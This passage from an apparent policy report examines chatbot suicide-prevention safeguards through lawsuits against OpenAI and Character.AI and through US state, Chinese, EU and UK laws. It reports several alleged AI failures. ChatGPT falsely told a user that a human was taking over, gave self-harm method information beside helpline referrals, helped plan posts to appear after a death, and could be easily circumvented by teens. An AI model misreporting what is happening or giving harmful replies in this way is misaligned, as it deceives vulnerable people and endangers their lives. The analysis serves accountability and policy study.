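Automatic termination is harder to justify. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI instead instructed it to give users space to feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". The family believes this put engagement ahead of safety. Yet a chatbot can stay in a conversation and still refuse to give dangerous information. If the complaint is accurate, ending the chat would have protected Adam from harmful replies, but a general rule of ending such chats would have the same drawbacks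 as a cooldown during a crisis.

The proposed reports to parents go further than the alerts OpenAI has since introduced, because they would cover every minor and any expression of suicidal thoughts. They might have reached Adam's parents months earlier, but they would also go to parents who contribute to their child's distress, as the school alerts did.

Audits would help outsiders judge all the other measures, provided the auditors test long conversations. The complaint cites OpenAI's published results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Anyone can check these numbers without waiting for a trial, though the two tests may differ in more than length.

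### When a chatbot falsely says that a human is taking over

Zane Shamblin, aged 23, also died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Silberling reports that in the conversation before his death, ChatGPT sent a message saying it was letting a human take over, although it could not do so. When he asked whether it could really connect him to someone, it replied that it could not and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very heavy.

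That November, OpenAI said it was reviewing the new filings. In February 2026, it asked people to reserve judgment on the mental health cases, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

Falsely telling a user that a person is taking over the chat may be worse than offering no handoff at all. Someone who believes that a trained person is about to join has a reason to wait instead of calling a helpline. When nobody comes, they may decide that other offers of help are false too. ChatGPT's reported explanation may also have been false, because chatbots can invent facts about how their own software works.

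A safety test that counts any mention of a human helper as a referral would score this failure as a success, even though the promised person did not exist. Testers should therefore check whether the promised person can appear.

This is also one of the few failures that a company could almost eliminate without judging the user's state of mind. The company knows whether its software has connected anyone, so it can block any reply claiming that a person is joining, reading or responding unless its records confirm it. The same check could catch false reassurance, such as ChatGPT telling a tester on a linked teen account that it would not contact their parents. The check has become more important as companies have added human reviewers and alerts, because users now have more reason to believe claims that a person is involved.

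### Garcia and the missing safeguards

Megan Garcia filed the first of these wrongful-death suits in October 2024, against Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders and Google, over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She blamed the app's design, including its failure to check users' ages and its lack of a way to report problems. Unlike in Raine, where the alleged failure came after detection, the app in Garcia allegedly lacked some of the basic features that an intervention depends on. For example, an app can't apply rules for children if it hasn't identified which users are children.

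Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech and that product liability law does not cover services or intangible ideas (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*). McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that Conway treated the app as a product because the complaint traced the harm to defects in its design. Such defects can include a missing age check, but not an idea that the chatbot expresses. Google and the founders also remained in the case, according to Tech Justice Law, a group that represented Garcia.

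The ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow the claim, so it did not establish that a missing safeguard caused the death. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a federal trial court. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

The ruling still gives companies a financial reason to add safeguards. It may also push them towards too many interventions, because a family can sue over a death but few people will sue over a needless banner or even an unwanted alert. Worse, a company concerned only with lawsuits might prefer not to scan for suicide risk at all, because the Raine complaint cites OpenAI's flags as evidence that the company knew about the danger. A legal duty to detect suicide risk would remove that option.

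### The cases by December 2026

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine and Shamblin, so one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The number had grown to 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The judge in charge, Ethan Schulman, faces the same question as Conway did. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt the company from strict product liability. Under that standard, the families would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. If OpenAI won this argument, the families would still have their negligence claims.

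Families and users have continued to sue. In June 2026, a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, survived and alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

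In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. Two are on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which both are now recovering. The third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal reports allegations that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that when Mathias asked in late March whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. On 22 April he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped.

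If that last allegation is accurate, the request was an unusually clear trigger, because it combined an intention to die with a practical step. It also came a year after Adam Raine's death, when OpenAI already offered parental alerts. Mathias's father said the family had not been worried about ChatGPT. Alerts that parents must set up are least likely to reach families like this one, who see no reason to use them.

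State governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT promoted suicide or failed to discourage it, and that users could easily get round some of its safeguards. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

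The state cases could produce evidence of how the safeguards perform across all users, possibly including the error rates that OpenAI has not published. A state that alleges misleading safety claims has reason to ask for this evidence, while a family has to show what happened to one person.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed high costs, possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it owes more than $50 million. The filing is not an admission that the app harmed anyone, and the lawsuits were only one of the company's problems. A bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and families with unpaid claims may have to compete with other creditors.

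Character.ai remains online while the company looks for a buyer. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announces that the company will wind down the platform if it finds no suitable buyer, and links to support resources for users. Some adults could then lose a companion they have talked to for years. The reaction to Replika's changes in 2023 suggests that a link may not be enough, and that the company should warn users well before the platform closes.

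### Where the safeguards allegedly failed

The table sorts the main allegations by the point at which protection failed. The Raine case appears four times because its complaint alleges several separate failures.

| Point of failure | Allegation | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | Raine: the last image scored 0%. Garcia: the app did not check ages | OpenAI: ChatGPT did not cause the death. Character Technologies: the chatbot is a service and its output is protected speech |
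| Trigger, but no escalation | Raine: 377 flagged messages led to no ended chat or human review | OpenAI: ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times |
| Referral ignored or bypassed | Raine: a teenager could easily get round the safeguards | OpenAI: he misused ChatGPT and did not heed its warnings |
| Harmful replies beside referrals | Raine: ChatGPT recommended helplines but also gave information about methods | OpenAI: the complaint quoted the chats selectively |
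| False claim of a response | Shamblin: ChatGPT said a human was taking over | OpenAI: reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court |

The Habib case is harder to classify. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave harmful replies and that nothing was escalated, but the published allegations don't establish whether a detector flagged anything or whether ChatGPT also recommended help. OpenAI's records could settle both questions.

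A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. A more sensitive detector might have caught Adam's last image, but someone needed to act on the 377 earlier flags. More referrals would not have corrected the harmful replies. A company that responds to a lawsuit by adding another helpline banner may therefore be adding to referrals that already worked and leaving the other failures unfixed.

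The allegation that chatbots gave harmful replies alongside referrals to help has the most support from outside the courts, since similar failures appeared in the simulated crises and in the chat logs of people who reported harm. Only one reported conversation shows a chatbot falsely saying that a human would take over, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Why the cases can't show how often interventions work

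Nearly all of these lawsuits were filed because somebody was harmed, so they rarely include people whom an intervention saved. Suppose two chatbots each have 100 users who would die by suicide without an intervention. One chatbot's referrals save 60 of them and the other's save none. If every bereaved family sued, there would be 140 lawsuits, all involving a referral that failed. Someone who read only the complaints would conclude that both chatbots' referrals were useless.

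The number of lawsuits depends not only on how well a chatbot's interventions work, but also on how many people use it, whether a family finds the conversations and whether it finds a lawyer. The Raines might never have known about ChatGPT's role if they had not searched Adam's devices. Someone who saw a banner, rang a helpline and felt better has no reason to sue. The complaints also leave out people whom a detector flagged by mistake.

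Researchers with access to company records could compare the interventions received by users who died and by similar users who lived. Even this comparison could mislead, because people in greater danger usually write more alarming messages and so trigger more referrals. Referrals could then appear to increase the risk of death even if they reduced it. Adam Raine was in great danger, which may be why he received more than 100 referrals. A trial that randomly assigns different kinds of referral avoids this problem.

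Because the plaintiffs Hill, Works and the man with bipolar disorder survived, they could provide evidence that the records can't by testifying about any warnings they saw, what they did next and what might have persuaded them to stop or get help.

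## What the law requires

A statute can set a company's duties in advance, whereas a court decides whether the company did enough after someone is harmed. By June 2026, 11 US states had passed chatbot laws, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all the companion chatbot laws enacted by then require a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Companies still mostly decide how certain a detection must be, whether a person reads the chat, whom to alert and what to do when the user refuses help.

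### SB 243, provision by provision

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, even if the company didn't design or sell it as a companion. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) concludes that the definition probably covers most general chatbots. The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, and simple voice assistants.

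A company may offer such a chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and it must publish the details. The protocol must include a crisis referral for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The law sets no threshold for detecting these expressions. In the invented example, Nora's message at 10:40 clearly calls for a referral, but lawyers could argue about whether her remark at 10:05 that she could sleep for a year does too. Companies have a reason to set a low threshold, because failing to show a referral banner might break the law, while showing a needless one does not.

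Once the chatbot shows Nora the helpline number, the company has probably met its duty under SB 243 to refer her. The law doesn't require the chatbot to ask why she won't call, and it doesn't mention human review or contact alerts.

The company must tell adults that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. A Replika user who knows what Replika is may never get this disclosure. If the company knows the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI. It must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that the law doesn't define how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count. Testers of ChatGPT's teen version saw no reminders when they spread three hours of use over several chats.

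Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". ZwillGen infers that simple keyword filters won't be enough. But the law names no method and sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so a detector that misses half of all cases might comply if its maker can cite a study. The phrase appears in the section on annual reports, so a company could argue that it governs only the reports. The requirement concerns suicidal thoughts rather than future attempts, so it doesn't conflict with NICE's advice against using risk scores to predict suicide.

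Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

### What a count of referrals rewards

From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. Oregon and Washington require companies to publish their number of referrals themselves.

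This number is a poor measure of safety. In the earlier calculation for a million users, the ordinary detector produced 11,335 flags and the stricter one 1,899. If every flag led to one referral banner, a company using the ordinary detector would report about six times as many referrals as one using the stricter detector, but would reach only one and a half times as many people at risk. The reports would not show how many referrals were needless or how many people at risk the detector missed.

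Repetition could inflate the referral count further. In the refusal audit, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help after nearly all ten refusals, so one conversation could add about 11 referrals if every repetition counts. A company that wants to look diligent therefore has a reason to have its chatbot repeat the hotline number instead of asking what is stopping the user from calling. Other companies may want a low count, because journalists could take a high one as a sign that the chatbot makes people suicidal.

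According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an early version of the bill would have required regular outside audits and made companies report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject. Counting detections would have been more useful alongside referrals than instead of them, since a large gap between the two would show that people were disclosing suicidal thoughts without getting a referral. The count of times the chatbot raised suicide would need a careful definition, or it would penalise a chatbot for asking whether someone is safe.

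### Adam's Law and the choice between a parent and a helpline

California's second law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. It also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) does not delay that deletion until July. On a plain reading, California will not require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

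The law sets a higher trigger for stronger action. If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child about the alert
- give the child a direct way to connect to 988 or a similar helpline.

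Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents, but the law's text allows them to offer the helpline connection instead. A company must tell parents, if practicable, when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, which is too late to prevent that harm.

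Letting a company choose between alerting a parent and offering a helpline connection has some merit, because a parent may be part of the danger. But the company will often know too little about the child's home to judge this. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it alerts a parent, but not if it offers the helpline connection. A company that wants to avoid storing evidence therefore has a reason to choose the helpline even when the parent could help more. The law doesn't specify whether software or a person must decide that a threat is imminent.

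By default, the law limits children to one hour of chatbot use at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The cooldown starts after a set amount of time, whether or not the child shows signs of dependence. The law makes no explicit exception for a child who discloses suicidal thoughts just before the time runs out.

Adam's Law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling children that it is conscious, discouraging breaks, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Unlike the imminent-threat rule, these duties don't require the company to judge a child's state of mind.

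Outside auditors must check compliance by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companion apps, including some that did badly in the simulated crises.

### New York's limits on memory

New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, protects users of all ages. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that the chatbot is not human. They must do this at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is not required more than once a day, and at least every three hours during continued use. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm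 or explain which efforts are reasonable. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

A second law, signed in October 2026, bans 12 "unsafe" features for minors from January 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers general chatbots as well as companions. One banned feature is using information about a minor's health or well-being that the chatbot learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

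New York's ban makes it harder for a chatbot to build intimacy by remembering a teenager's troubles, but it may also prevent the chatbot from remembering signs of danger from earlier conversations. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, are meant to connect a suicide plan that a 15-year-old describes on Monday with an ambiguous question the teenager asks on Tuesday. New York's law has no safety exception. California's new law also turns off memory by default, but it lets companies use information needed to keep a child safe. New York's Attorney General could issue a similar clarification, although a rule might not be able to create an exception that the statute lacks.

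The law also bans unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Asking about safety immediately after a disclosure should be allowed, but returning to the subject after the teenager has moved on to medieval history, as some chatbots did in the refusal audit, is riskier. Gluck, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), warns that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

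### What other states add

Of the three states Gluck compares, only Oregon deals with what happens after a referral. From January 2027, if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the company must use clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention". The law doesn't define that term, so a question about barriers, a safety plan and a human reviewer could each qualify. Leaving the choice open seems sensible while nobody knows which works best, but a company could claim that repeating the number is enough.

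Washington's law, which takes effect on the same day, extends detection to eating disorders. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI every hour to minors and every three hours to adults. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting its disclosure. That could cover a message like the one in which ChatGPT allegedly told Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over.

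Connecticut and Rhode Island extend their crisis protocols to threats against other people, according to MultiState. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they are talking to an AI, while Idaho and Nebraska require these reminders only for minors.

### A bill that would require a pause

California legislators have also considered a mandatory cooldown. The PAUSE Act originally proposed a 20-minute pause if a user repeated or escalated a statement of intent to harm themselves or others. According to the California Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026), the amended bill would suspend the account after multiple such statements within 72 hours, until a person reviewed the case. The detector would have to analyse context as well as keywords. CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) last records the bill reaching the state Senate in May 2026.

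The pause is meant to interrupt rumination and encourage the user to seek human contact. No trial has shown that such a pause helps, but the idea deserves to be taken seriously because the bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, runs a suicide prevention centre. The original pause had a known end, after 20 minutes. Under the amended bill, Nora could lose the chat after a second disclosure at eleven at night and wait until morning for a reviewer.

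### China's rules

China's draft rules went further than any of these state laws. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a tiered system in which the chatbot would give prepared supportive responses to risks to life, health or property. A human operator would take over if a user expressed an intention to die by suicide or to self-harm. The company would also have to notify a guardian or emergency contact promptly, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The draft also called for users to be reminded to pause once they had used the chatbot continuously for two hours.

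Five government bodies issued the final measures in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July (*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, Science and Technology Daily, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a human personality and sustain emotional interaction (Just Security). Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins). The takeover and the alert to a guardian come from the draft, so they are safer to treat as proposals than as current duties.

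A takeover would answer the criticism that chatbot companies' reviewers can't talk to the user, but it would take many staff. If an estimated 1.35 million users a week each needed a half-hour conversation, a service the size of ChatGPT would need about 17,000 full-time staff. At the same rate, an app with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 such conversations a week. Two people could cover those hours, but keeping one person on duty day and night takes more than four full-time staff.

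### Federal bills and other countries

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026) says that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people they are interacting with an AI unless this is obvious. It also bans some systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but it doesn't specifically require a crisis referral. The UK's Online Safety Act was written for search engines and services where users share content, so private conversations with a chatbot can fall outside it. In February 2026, the government announced it would extend the Act's illegal-content duties to all AI chatbots. Australia's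 online safety codes require companion chatbot companies to keep sexual, suicide and self-harm content away from children. They regulate what the chatbot produces more than how it responds to a disclosure.

The table compares the main rules. The enforcement details for Oregon come from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) and those for Washington from Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

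| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Required response | Who is protected | Enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Suicidal or self-harm statement | Crisis referral | All users | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law | Credible and imminent threat | Parent alert or direct helpline access | Under-18s | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child for each violation; lawsuits over actual harm | July 2027 for most duties |
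| New York, 2025 law | Suicidal or self-harm statement; three-hour timer | Crisis referral; AI disclosure | All users | Attorney General, up to $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
| New York, 2026 law | Unsafe chatbot features | Remove the features | Under-18s | Attorney General, up to $25,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| Oregon | Suicidal or self-harm statement, then further statements | Crisis referral, then "additional intervention" | All users | Private lawsuits, $1,000 per violation | January 2027 |
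| Washington | Self-harm or eating disorder statement; timer | Crisis referral; AI disclosure | All users, with more frequent notices for minors | Private lawsuits; courts can triple damages, up to a $25,000 cap | January 2027 |
| China | In the draft, stated suicidal intent | In the draft, human takeover and a guardian or contact alert | Users of human-like services | Cyberspace regulators | July 2026, final measures |
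| EU, AI Act | Interaction with an AI that isn't obvious | AI disclosure | All users | National authorities | August 2026 |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Illegal or harmful content on covered services | Risk assessment and content controls | All users, with extra duties for children | Ofcom | 2025 for the main duties |
| Australia, safety codes | Children's access to harmful content | Age checks and content controls | Under-18s | eSafety Commissioner | March 2026 |

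### Privacy limits on reviewers and alerts

A message about suicidal thoughts is sensitive health information, but HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, usually doesn't protect it when a user sends it to a chatbot. HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. If the user told a therapist the same thing, HIPAA would limit what the therapist could share but would allow disclosure to prevent a serious and imminent threat. An ordinary chatbot company is bound instead by its own privacy promises, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce, and by state laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, generally requires consent to share consumer health data unless sharing is necessary for a service the person requested.

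Adam's Law allows companies to use and share children's data to protect their safety, which would allow human review. Companies must also warn children with linked accounts that a parent may receive an alert. The three-year record may help a family learn what happened, but it intrudes more on privacy because it also preserves the disclosures of children whom the detector flagged by mistake.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is stricter. It bans most processing of health data unless an exception applies. Two especially relevant exceptions are explicit consent and protecting the life of someone who is physically or legally unable to consent. The second would be hard to use for a message to Nora's sister while Nora is still typing. It would fit better if Nora had stopped responding after an attempt. UK law has a further exception for safeguarding children and some adults at risk, which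 can apply without consent in limited circumstances.

These rules favour an alert that the user sets up in advance, like OpenAI's Trusted Contact. A company should not hide consent to the alert in its general terms, and that consent doesn't automatically cover sharing a transcript. The company should also ask separately about human review.

### A general duty or a list of rules

Earlier versions of Adam's Law would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of specified harms to minors. The bill digests collected by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators removed this general duty, along with punitive damages. The enacted law relies instead on specific duties and risk assessments.

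Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. It argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary safeguards, and that this duty, combined with required testing, would probably have exposed the missing referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. A general duty could also cover failures that the law doesn't specifically list, such as a chatbot inventing a human helper.

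In the ChatGPT example, most of the benefit seems to come from the testing requirement, and a law can require tests without imposing a general duty. The duty would mainly add liability when a company tests badly or ignores the results. That is an advantage for families, but it could encourage over-monitoring, because a company that expects a jury to ask why it missed a warning has a reason to scan every chat, keep more of each one and alert more people.

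Specific rules are easier to follow and give users more warning of what may happen, but they can also require or forbid the wrong thing. New York's memory rule could block a useful safeguard, and the PAUSE Act would require a response that nobody has tested. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed even the modest duties in SB 243, and the Senate committee noted that required protocols and disclosures raise free-speech questions.

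The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone knows what reasonable care requires. It clearly rules out giving instructions about suicide methods, so a law can ban them. The right response to a user who has refused a helpline is not clear enough to write into law, and a court would have little more evidence about it than a legislator. In such cases, a law could require companies to test their response, publish its error rates and follow up the people affected, without prescribing the response itself. If the duty of care came with a matching duty not to disclose more than necessary, a company would also have to defend the alerts it sent by mistake.
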